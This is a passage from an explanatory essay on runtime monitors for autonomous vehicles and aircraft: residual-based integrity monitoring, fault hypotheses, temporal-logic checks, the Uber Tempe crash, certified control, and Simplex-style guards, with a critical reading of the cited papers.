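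Suppose the taxiing aircraft had four independent measurements of its offset from the centreline, each with a typical error of 1 metre. The measurements are 9.4, 9.9, 10.4 and 3.9 metres. The true offset is 9.9 metres, so the last one has the same 6-metre error that took the aircraft off the runway in the earlier example. With one unknown, the best fit is the average, 8.4 metres, and the residuals are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and −4.5 metres. The squares of the residuals sum to 27.5. Noise alone would push this sum above 16.3 only once in 1,000 times, so the monitor raises an alarm.

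The monitor can then look for the faulty reading by leaving out each reading in turn. Without the 3.9, the squares of the remaining residuals add up to only 0.5, but they still add up to more than 22 when any other single reading is left out. The monitor can therefore discard the 3.9 and use the average of the rest, which is 9.9 metres.

This reasoning fails if several readings are wrong in the same way. If three read 3.9 and one reads 9.9, the monitor discards the correct one. If all four are 6 metres too low, they agree as well as before and the monitor raises no alarm. Any set of errors that matches some other possible position moves the estimate but leaves the residual unchanged.

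RAIM therefore needs a stated assumption, called a fault hypothesis, about which faults can occur, how many can occur at once and how often. Bruvik and colleagues point out that without one, the largest undetected error is infinite.

### Protection levels

A fault can also be too small to trigger an alarm and still move the estimate. The protection level is a bound on the error that may remain. It is the smallest distance L for which

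Σ P(H_S) × P(error > L and no alarm, given H_S) ≤ I

The sum runs over every set S of measurements that might be faulty, including the empty set. P(H_S) is the probability that exactly the measurements in S are faulty, and I is the permitted risk. If L exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the current manoeuvre, the system reports that it is unavailable.

In the example, suppose each measurement independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, and the permitted risk is 1 in 100,000. Engineers might assign half of this risk to ordinary noise and half to faults. The chance that one of the four measurements is faulty is about 4 in 10,000, so the monitor may miss up to 1.25% of faults. It would miss a 7-metre error in one measurement about that often, and the error would move the average of the four by 1.75 metres. Noise could add 2.28 metres at its half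 of the permitted risk. The protection level is therefore about 4 metres.

The runway controller can tolerate errors of up to 5 metres, so it could safely use this average. The controller's proof lacked the premise that the perception error stays within a bound, and the calculation supplies it without requiring the aircraft's true position. But engineers have to justify a noise model and a fault hypothesis.

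### Runway corners as measurements

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies the residual test to a landing camera, with the corners of the runway in place of the satellites. A neural network estimates the horizontal and vertical image coordinates of the four corners, which gives eight measurements. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so there are two more measurements than unknowns.

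For each corner, the network produces a map of likely locations and takes their weighted average. It also estimates the standard deviation of its error in each coordinate. Its training rewards estimates that match the errors it actually makes. A conventional program then searches for the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. Because the positions of the real corners on the ground are known, the program can calculate where they should appear from that pose. The monitor compares these locations with the network's and raises an alarm if the differences are too large for the estimated noise. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the final decision the wrong way round and would reject the most consistent images.)

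They trained the network on 10,093 images of landing approaches and validated it on 1,261 others. The best version was wrong by half a pixel on average. With a slightly less accurate version, the residuals on the validation images closely followed the chi-squared curve, as the theory requires.

To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues took the network's predictions and moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, imitating a mistake they had seen the network make. No pose fits both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones, so the residuals became very large and clearly separated the altered cases from the normal ones. The monitor can therefore detect a gross error without the ground truth, but they tested it on only one kind of fault, which they had inserted themselves.

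They also acknowledge that the test weakens as the errors at different corners become more correlated. For example, if all four corners are 10 pixels too far to the left, a slightly different heading explains their positions almost perfectly.

### How large the bounds are

The residual test does not limit the error that remains when there is no alarm. Bruvik and colleagues add this limit. For each component j of the pose, such as height, their protection level is

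L_j = g_j λ + k σ_j

The first term covers undetected faults. Here λ is the size of residual that the monitor would miss with the permitted probability, and g_j is the largest shift in the estimate that a fault can cause per unit of residual. The second term covers noise, where σ_j is the standard deviation of the estimate and k depends on the permitted risk. In the example with four offsets, the first term was 1.75 metres and the second was 2.28 metres.

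Bruvik and colleagues calculated the bounds for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, assuming a typical error of one pixel. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the runway's four corners gave a bound of more than 700 metres along the direction of flight. The sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 metres, far too loose for landing on a runway of that width. One reason is that when the runway is seen head-on, moving forward changes the image in almost the same way as tilting the nose.

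If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the bounds at the same distance shrink to about 2.5 metres sideways, about 6 metres vertically and under 140 metres forward. The safety argument then depends on that instrument as well. Engineers could also use more points on the runway. At a distance of 1 kilometre, going from 4 points to 30 reduces the forward bound from over 400 metres to under 26.

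### Fault rates for a neural network

All these figures depend on how noisy the network's estimates are and how often they are badly wrong. The network has a partial counterpart to the satellite noise model. On the validation images, its estimates of its own error were close to correct but somewhat too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%, which would increase the protection level by the same percentage, since it is proportional to the noise. But they warn that the network may be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. Like conformal bounds, the noise model therefore applies only while conditions resemble those in the data.

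The fault rate has much less support. Engineers have historical monitoring data for satellites, but Bruvik and colleagues know of no comparable model for a network's keypoints, the points it locates in an image. They assume that each keypoint fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and leave finding the real rate to future work.

More data could establish the fault rate for a given set of conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 independent keypoints without a fault. The 1,261 validation images contain 5,044 corner keypoints, so even if none had a fault, they would show only that the rate is below about 6 in 10,000.

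The independence assumption is harder to defend, because when the network misplaces the far end of a runway, it misplaces two corners at once. With four corners, the protection level can cover only single faults, because a double fault leaves two corners, which provide only four measurements for six unknowns. The 184-metre error is therefore outside the fault hypothesis, even though the residual test happened to detect it.

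If corners fail independently, the chance of two faults in one image is about 6 in 100 million, which is small enough to ignore. But the chance of at least one fault is 4 in 10,000, so if more than one in 40 faulty images has a second faulty corner, the chance of a double fault exceeds the whole permitted risk of 1 in 100,000.

Using more keypoints makes double faults more likely. With 30 independent keypoints there are 435 pairs, and the chance of at least two faults rises to about 4 in a million, almost half the permitted risk. Bruvik and colleagues can include double faults in the calculation once there are at least five keypoints, though this makes the bounds somewhat larger. But they propose placing the additional points along the runway's edges, and a network that mistakes a taxiway for the edge of the runway could misplace every point on that side.

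### Consistency over time

A monitor can also compare a system's outputs over time. Physical objects do not usually vanish or turn into something else, so a sudden change may be a perception error. Engineers can write such expectations in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives an example from earlier research. If the system classifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it should still classify it as a cyclist, with probability above 0.6, in each of the next five frames.

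This rule is a complete specification, and a computer can check it without ground truth or any definition in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues describe PerceMon, a monitor that evaluates such rules on the positions, classes and confidence levels that a detector reports. PerceMon's performance drops quickly as the number of objects in a frame grows.

They also note that the delay before a monitor detects an error can itself be dangerous. At 10 frames per second, a five-frame delay lasts half a second, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time.

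### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
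| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's previous positions to predict its path. It therefore recognised only 1.2 seconds before impact that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

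A rule that an object should keep its class for half a second would have exposed the problem by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. The car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so an alarm that triggered immediate braking could have prevented the crash. The cyclist rule would have been too late, because the software did not stop classifying her as a bicycle until 1.5 seconds before impact, when about 28 metres remained.

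Both rules also refer to "the same object", so the monitor has to link successive detections of one object. The radar had already detected the woman when the laser scanner first did, but Uber's software then treated her as a new object. A monitor that relied on the same tracking might have had nothing to compare.

The usefulness of such a rule also depends on how often harmless objects change class in ordinary driving. If the car had braked at every change, Uber might have faced the false alarms it was trying to avoid.

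After the crash, Uber corrected the software itself. The new version kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer had the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

### Rules based on learned likeness

The cyclist rule needs a detector that can recognise cyclists. The embedding temporal logic of Kapoor and colleagues instead measures how closely the current image resembles reference images. Engineers can combine these measurements using "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, they can specify that a robot that has picked up an object must not drop it until the robot reaches a deposit box.

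Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated drives in which a vehicle had to reach some places and avoid others. The monitor matched the ground truth more than 96% of the time. It detected 83% of the moments when the vehicle was at a goal, and 87% of its reports that the vehicle was at a goal were correct. A more permissive threshold, set by conformal prediction, raised the detection rate to 93% but lowered the share of correct reports to 79%.

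The permissive threshold is safer for a condition such as "near an obstacle", where a missed detection is dangerous. It would be less safe for "the robot is holding the object securely", because the monitor would more often report a secure grip when there was none. An engineer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse for each condition.

On recordings of real robots, the monitor correctly identified the order of the steps in four of five episodes. It failed in the fifth, where the network that compares images didn't distinguish different steps well enough. In a simulated block-sorting task, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was only 0.59 out of 1.

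The temporal part of such a rule has an exact meaning, but the rule's conditions depend on the chosen reference images and thresholds. The conditions also usually share one image-comparison network, so a change in lighting that causes errors in that network could affect all of them. Unlike satellite measurements, the conditions provide little independent evidence about each other.

### Finding the faulty module

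When two parts of a perception system disagree, a monitor still has to work out which one is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone represent the problem as a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the failures that could affect its result. A program then searches for the smallest set of failures that explains all the results.

Their simplest example has a laser detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their outputs. One test compares the laser's obstacles with the camera's, and another compares the camera's with the combined list. If both tests find a mismatch, either the camera detector has failed, possibly along with one or both of the other modules, or it is right and the other two have failed. If engineers assume that only one module has failed, it must be the camera detector, so the diagnosis depends on this fault hypothesis as much as on the tests.

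*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) explains how many failures such a system can identify, drawing on 1960s research about groups of processors that test each other. A group is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty member when at most t are faulty. This requires at least 2t + 1 members, each tested by at least t others. Four members are therefore too few to identify two faults, because if two report one position and two report another, there is no way to tell from the results which pair is right.

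Five processors can be enough to identify two faults, but if they are arranged in a ring where each tests only the next, they can reliably identify only one. If the first processor is faulty and accepts the second, we can't tell whether the second is faulty too, because no other processor tests it.

There can also be fewer independent measurements than modules. In the paper's example of a car that estimates its own position, one module compares successive laser scans and another compares the scans with a map. A dirty laser sensor could make both wrong, so one cause would count as two of the faults the theorem allows.

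Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone also consider tests that can give wrong results. In their probabilistic version, each failure i has a probability dᵢ of being detected if it is present and a probability aᵢ of causing a false alarm if it is absent. The probability that the test passes is the product of (1 − dᵢ) for the failures that are present and (1 − aᵢ) for those that are absent.

Suppose the laser and camera detectors each have d = 0.9 and a = 0.02. The formula gives about a 90% chance of an alarm if only the camera misses a pedestrian, and 99% if both detectors do. But if both miss the pedestrian, their lists of obstacles would agree and the test would probably pass. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone recognise this possibility when they describe other kinds of test, but under this formula, a shared failure is easier to detect than a single one.

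They tested their methods in a driving simulator with Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The monitors usually ran in less than 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident. This is good evidence that cross-checking is practical for the failures they simulated.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

None of these monitors can detect errors that agree with each other. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both mistake a pedestrian for a signpost, and a detector that misses an obstacle in every frame is consistent over time. If Uber's software had classified the woman as an unknown object throughout, it would still have treated her as stationary, and no rule that flags changes of class would have raised an alarm.

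A monitor that checks for agreement therefore replaces the claim that perception is correct with the claim that errors will rarely agree. The fault hypothesis states that claim. (How shared failures affect the combined reliability of several monitors is a separate calculation.)

### Testing a fault hypothesis

A fault hypothesis can be a real specification. For example, it can state precisely that at most one corner in an image has an error outside its estimated noise, and that each corner fails no more than once in 10,000 images. Engineers can test this claim about the network's errors on labelled images by counting faulty corners and noting which ones fail together. They do not have to define a runway in pixels, so the hypothesis avoids part of the difficulty that critics of monitors describe.

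The most important part of this statement may also be the hardest to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 40 faulty images has a second faulty corner, engineers would need about 120 faulty images, none with a second faulty corner. At the assumed fault rate, they would have to label about 300,000 images to find that many. The result would apply only to similar conditions and to that version of the network.

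A hypothesis also has to list the possible faults. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone assume that designers know them, and argue that this assumption is not restrictive because designers can always add an "unknown failure" to the list. That entry makes the list complete, but a monitor can find an unknown failure only if it happens to disturb one of the tests.

Engineers can make the hypothesis easier to defend by choosing measurements with different causes of error. In the earlier example, where the centreline is painted three metres off, a neural network and a conventional vision program that both follow the line would agree on the wrong position. A GPS receiver does not use the line, so it could reveal the error if its own error is well below three metres.

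## Monitors that check a simpler physical property

One reply to the critics of monitors is that engineers can give up on specifying correct perception and choose a weaker property that they can state in terms of distances. For example, a solid obstacle blocks a laser beam whether it is a pedestrian or a parked van, so a monitor could check that the path ahead is physically clear without recognising anything in it.

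The simplest of these monitors run on slow machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a rover whose monitor and safe controller use laser data but no camera. They discard points above the rover's height of half a metre and reduce the rest to three distances, measured straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. In *ADAPT* (2025), an autonomous forklift for construction sites brakes for any object that rises above an assumed ground plane and overlaps its path.

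On a highway, a monitor this simple would have the problem with falling snow that Jackson and colleagues described. Their design, certified control, leaves the difficult part to the untrusted software.

### Finding and checking

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and confirm the result. They don't need to know or trust the method used to find the factors.

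In certified control, the main controller must send a certificate with every action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor tests the evidence against rules that engineers wrote in advance, and blocks or replaces the action if the evidence fails. The controller can use any neural network to select the readings, but it cannot alter them because the sensor signs them cryptographically and the monitor verifies the signature.

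Some answers have no evidence that is easy to check. Jackson and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. A matching between the points proves that they do, but there is no equally simple proof that they don't. A car also needs evidence of an absence, because it must establish that nothing is in its way. A laser sensor (LiDAR) supplies this evidence directly, since each reading shows that nothing blocked the beam between the sensor and the point that reflected it.

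### The argument from point spacing

The certificate for driving straight ahead is a grid of laser readings that covers the cross-section of the lane. The monitor works out where each beam crosses an imaginary upright plane at the car's stopping distance, and then makes three checks:

- Distance: every reading is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
- Spread: each row of points reaches from one side of the lane to the other, and the rows reach from the bottom of the region to the top.
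- Density: neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than set limits, and no point strays too far from the stated height of its row.

If the points in a row are at most 10 centimetres apart, any obstacle wider than that covers at least one point. The same reasoning applies vertically, so an obstacle within the stopping distance that is wide and tall enough must block at least one beam in the grid. That beam's reading would be too short, and the certificate would fail the distance check. A certificate that passes therefore rules out any obstacle above a known size within the stopping distance. Nearer obstacles are even more likely to block a beam, since one halfway to the plane blocks an area of the plane twice as wide and twice as tall as itself.

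This is a complete specification, and it does not refer to cars, pedestrians or snow. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks. They also proved the stepping argument for a single line of points and confirmed it with Z3, an automated theorem prover, for every number of points from 3 to 99.

The Z3 check does not cover the step from one line to a two-dimensional grid, and the published size limit appears to contain a small mistake there. The limit sets the minimum height of a detectable obstacle at the row spacing plus the permitted deviation of a point from its row. With a spacing of 20 centimetres and a deviation of 5, that is 25 centimetres. But if two rows are at heights of 20 and 40 centimetres, a point in the lower row may be at 15 centimetres and the point above it at 45, which leaves room for an object 28 centimetres tall. The deviation should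 count twice, making the limit 30 centimetres. The mistake is easy to correct, and it could be found because the specification is short enough to check by hand.

### Tests with confetti and cables

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The controller labelled laser points with unusually few neighbours as snow and left them out of the certificate. This left holes in the grid, but the remaining points were still close enough together that the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear.

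They then altered the controller to wrongly filter out thin obstacles, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches. This time the missing points left too wide a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor only measures the gap, so it doesn't have to distinguish snowflakes from branches. In a whiteout, the controller would have too few points left for a valid certificate, and the car would have to stop.

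By the definitions given earlier, the confetti test is evidence that the monitor is tolerant, and the cable test is evidence that it is sensitive. Both tests were demonstrations on a model car, and neither measured the rate of false or missed alarms.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the controller that filters the snow and builds the certificate. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries, so the ratio of almost 70 to 1 depends heavily on whether the libraries are counted. Counting them is reasonable, since a monitor that filtered snow in the same way would need them too. The difference in size would probably be larger in a real car, where perception also includes neural networks and the monitor could stay the same size.

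The prototype did not sign its laser readings, so a faulty controller could have fabricated readings of an empty road. In timing tests, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the sensor and the monitor, which is fast enough for driving. The signature also has to cover the time of the reading, because a genuine reading from a minute ago may show an empty road that is no longer empty. A separate prototype for camera images included both signatures and timestamps and detected controllers that sent altered or outdated images.

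### What a clear path leaves out

The certificate contains only shapes and sizes. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole, so the monitor would stop the car for either. A tall, very thin pole or a slanted object might fit between the points. Low horizontal objects are a particular problem because the sensor scans at fixed vertical angles, so its rows spread further apart with distance. A clean sheet of glass could also let the beams through.

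Jackson and colleagues argue that such limitations weaken the safety property but not its "credibility". They are right about the size limits, because engineers can say exactly which obstacles the certificate does not rule out, whereas nobody can list the errors that a monitor based on familiarity will miss. To turn the property into a claim about collisions, engineers would need to know how often cars meet dangerous objects below the size limit. They would have to measure this on real roads, but the figure would not change each time developers retrained the network.

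The argument is weaker when applied to the monitor's assumptions. The monitor may certify a path that is not clear if the sensor reports a false distance or the car needs longer to stop than the certificate states. It may also do so if the certificate covers the wrong strip of road, because finding the lane is a separate problem. These errors would make the guarantee false, so confidence in it cannot be higher than confidence in the sensor, the brakes and the position of the lane.

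The certificate also doesn't account for how obstacles move, because it describes the road at one moment. In the Tempe crash described earlier, a certificate that covered only the car's own lane would not have failed until the woman entered that lane. By then the car was too close to stop, although braking would still have reduced the speed of impact.

In *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, November 2026), an untrusted program also proposes a robot's movements and a separate verifier checks them. The verifier confirms that the robot's whole body clears every obstacle and that the robot can stop inside its goal. But it takes the obstacles from a map, and one of the paper's stated assumptions is that the map covers all occupied space. The method therefore still relies on perception, because it doesn't check whether perception missed something.

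Their results also show that certificates can be hard to find. They could certify another planner's routes on only 13 of 139 tasks, although that planner had found routes for 119. Their own planner, which searches for movements that will pass the check, obtained certificates for 61. A rejected plan may be safe, so how often the monitor intervenes depends on the controller as well as the road.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

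Certified control keeps perception out of the monitor. A group that includes Lui Sha, who introduced Simplex, instead puts a simple form of perception inside the monitor and proves what it can detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a car must stay out of the total area that obstacles occupy to avoid a collision. This area is the same however one labels or divides the obstacles, so the car doesn't need to classify them. It needs to know how far away each one is, to within a stated error, and which line on the road it cannot cross without hitting that obstacle.

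They analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates laser points on the ground from points on obstacles. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and works upward. On a flat road, the line from each point to the next is level. If the slope of this line changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle.

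From the sensor's height and the angles of its beams, Bansal and colleagues calculated how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. They simplified the result to a straight line:

y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For the laser sensor on Waymo's cars, the exact minimum height was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

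The guarantee has three conditions. Beams that hit a solid object must return a strong enough signal, which may not happen in fog or when the surface is very dark, shiny or transparent. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means just under 20 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of the obstacle. A missing signal is more dangerous for this algorithm than for certified control. If a black surface absorbs the beams, the algorithm may miss the object, whereas a certificate would have a gap where the readings should be.

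Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the method to apply and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all. They judged that the human-made label was too large or misplaced in 153 cases, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

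The 7,565 cases were not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. If they had been, finding no misses would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 4 in 10,000. The result also relies on the researchers' own judgement in the 163 disputed cases. The proof is therefore the stronger evidence, but it covers only the separation of obstacles from the ground. The full algorithm also groups points and filters out noise, and nobody has yet proved that these later steps never remove a real obstacle.

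### From a detection limit to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* uses this algorithm to monitor a self-driving system. The monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the neural network's list. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car might hit, the monitor applies the brakes.

Engineers can calculate the speed at which this is certain to work. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vL during a processing delay of L seconds, and another v²/(2a) while braking at a rate a. The maximum safe speed is the one at which these add up to the available stopping distance D:

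vL + v²/(2a) = D

D is the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect the smallest obstacle that matters, less a safety margin. Regulators would have to decide how small that obstacle is. In the paper's simulation it was the back of a parked car, 0.75 metres high. With a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the maximum safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. The sensor had a range of 100 metres, but the car had to be able to stop within 21 metres because the sensor's beams were too far apart to guarantee detecting such a low obstacle from farther away.

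The researchers ran 2,400 simulations with different speeds and distances. In some, they deleted the obstacle from the neural network's output. In those runs, the monitored car did as well as a car that had braked from the start, as long as it was below the speed limit. These results support the calculation, but every run tested the same situation, a stationary vehicle in the car's path.

Bad weather reduces the guaranteed speed. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a laser's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated sensor would then reach 10 metres in haze, which by the same formula gives a safe speed of about 12 metres per second. In dense fog it would reach only 1 metre. Its lowest beam hits the ground 3.9 metres away, so one of the conditions for detection would fail and the guarantee would not hold at any speed. The car also has to know its sensor's current range,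 and the researchers leave it to others to work out how to calculate that accurately. An engineer who relies on the speed limit therefore also needs a trustworthy measurement of visibility.

The monitor protects only against missed obstacles. *Perception Simplex* gives the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the monitor brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the monitor returns control, even if the car then hits the animal, because the monitor cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse accident.

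### Letting the learned system help

A monitor that recognises nothing may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* tries to avoid such stops by letting the monitor and the learned system exchange information.

The monitor uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. The monitor also sends the missed obstacles to the learned system, which can then plan a new route. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it, and otherwise the monitor brakes.

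The second exchange is easy to justify, because the monitor checks the new plan like any other. The first is riskier, because it makes the monitor depend on learned output. *Synergistic Simplex* proves that the original guarantee still holds when obstacle detection fails but lane detection is correct. It also proves that the monitor must not use any output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a single error could then cause both to fail.

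The simulations tested each exchange separately, with stationary obstacles that the learned system had missed. The table gives the results for the first exchange, with 10 runs per entry.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in all 10 | Completed all 10 |
| *Perception Simplex* | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 1 |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | Stopped safely in all 10 | Completed 7 |

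The lane information prevented most of the needless stops without causing a collision. In a different simulator, where the car could plan a new route around an obstacle in its lane, it completed 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both exchanges in one system.

*Synergistic Simplex* is less safe than *Perception Simplex* when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose that the lane error alone then has a 20% chance of making the car unsafe, the missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing intervenes, and the lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the monitor. Under the paper's formulas, the car has a 92% chance of becoming unsafe without a monitor, 20% with *Perception Simplex* and 56% with *Synergistic Simplex*. The paper calls the added risk marginal, but that is true only if joint failures are rare or lane errors seldom mislead the monitor.

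There is reason to doubt that simultaneous failures are rare. The paper counts lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in its main experiment, one neural network produced both from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could disrupt both. The researchers assumed that lane detection was correct.

### Lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians

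Finding the lane is harder to reduce to geometry than finding a clear path. Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for this, in which the controller supplies a signed image and its estimated lane lines as curves. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and that the image contains suitable edges or bright lines along them. On recorded drives, the monitor caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected correct lanes when the paint had faded or other cars hid the lines.

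A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier might pass both checks. The researchers therefore added laser readings to show that the lines lie on the ground, and the monitor then rejected a false line they had taped to a raised platform. However, the monitor relied on the controller for the location of the ground. The researchers have not formally verified either lane monitor, and they consider the image certificate inherently less trustworthy than the laser one because lane lines are a "social convention".

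Traffic lights depend even more on convention. A single laser reading is evidence that a line through space was clear, but a green pixel could come from a traffic light, a shop sign or a reflection. Engineers could require the controller to supply signed pixels from the place where a map shows the light. The monitor could then check their colour with a simple rule, but the guarantee would depend on the map, the camera's alignment and a record of which light applies to which lane. The guarantee would not cover a temporary light or a police officer directing traffic.

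Current observations cannot prove what a pedestrian is about to do, but engineers can replace the prediction with a physical limit. *Perception Simplex* does this when it checks whether an obstacle could reach the car's path before the car has stopped. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared takes two seconds to stop, and in that time a person running at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres. A monitor that allowed for that movement would not need to predict anyone's intentions, but it would brake for almost everyone walking beside the road.

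## Layered designs that end in a conventionally assured guard

A monitor that brakes for almost everyone beside the road might be tolerable if it seldom had to act. Bloomfield and Rushby base their defence of layered monitoring on this idea in a report last revised in June 2025. They agree with critics that nobody can yet assure learned perception and that a system often cannot check it at runtime. They therefore put a simple, conventionally engineered guard underneath the learned components and base the safety argument on that guard.

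Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". Engineers treat the learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may have to use AI too.

### Guards with and without learned perception

A self-driving car needs a world model, which is a record of its surroundings and a way to predict what will happen next. Learned perception builds the record, and planning software uses the record to choose an action. Engineers can write a guard that simulates each proposed action against the world model and blocks any that would cause a collision. The physics is well understood, so they can verify the guard's code. But if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, the guard will approve a path that hits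 her.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards are assured and use no machine learning, for either perception or action, and "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on machine learning, usually for perception. Even if a guard's code is fully verified, the system is unassuredly guarded if that guard relies on the main system's world model.

Their main example of assured guarding is the unmanned aircraft mentioned earlier, which has to stay inside a block of airspace, or geofence. If it is about to leave, the guard overrides the AI through a conventional guidance system. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down at 4 metres per second squared. It travels 20 metres during the guard's one-second reaction time and another 50 metres while braking. Its measured position may also be wrong by 5 metres, so the guard has to take over 75 metres from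 the boundary to be sure of stopping the drone inside the fence. This specification is complete and does not refer to images. It protects people outside the fence but would not stop the drone from hitting another aircraft inside.

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on conventional engineering for the guard because of the limits of testing. By their calculation, one system would have to be tested for about 115,000 years to show that it meets the failure rate that commercial aviation requires. Testing provides stronger evidence when engineers already understand the design. If they are 95% confident that a component has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand hours of testing could therefore support a first year in which all copies together run for 100,000 hours, and experience from that year would help to justify the next. Engineers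 can have this prior confidence in a short braking program, but not in a neural network whose workings they don't understand.

### Eight ways to arrange the layers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. Here, an action guard checks proposed actions against a world model built by learned perception, and a backup guard has its own conventional view of the surroundings.

| Design | Assurance for the whole system |
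|---|---|
| Learned perception and control with no guard | None |
| Learned perception and control with an assured backup guard | Strong, for the hazards the backup covers |
| Action guard that shares the main world model | None |
| Action guard that shares the main world model, plus an assured backup | Strong, and the backup should act less often |
| Action guard with its own learned perception and world model | None |
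| Two different perception systems that build one world model, plus an action guard | Weak |
| Two perception systems, an action guard and an assured backup | Strong, with some assurance that the backup will seldom act |
| Two perception systems, an action guard, several specialised backups and a detector that selects among them | Strong, if the detector is assured too |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described earlier, is an action guard that shares the main world model, so it can catch a bad plan but not a pedestrian missing from that model.

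Giving the guard its own learned perception could help. The main system must predict how people will move, so it has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians and work out where people are looking. The guard could just draw a generous "safety box" around every object. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is hard to produce credible evidence that this simpler perception is more trustworthy, though one would expect it to be. The two separate world models will also sometimes disagree, causing false alarms.

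They prefer to combine two different perception systems into one world model, although combining them carelessly can cause new failures, as in the Tempe crash. They consider predictive processing, which is also a theory of human perception, the most promising method. The system uses its world model to predict sensor readings, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. A large error counts as a surprise, and a slower process tries to explain it.

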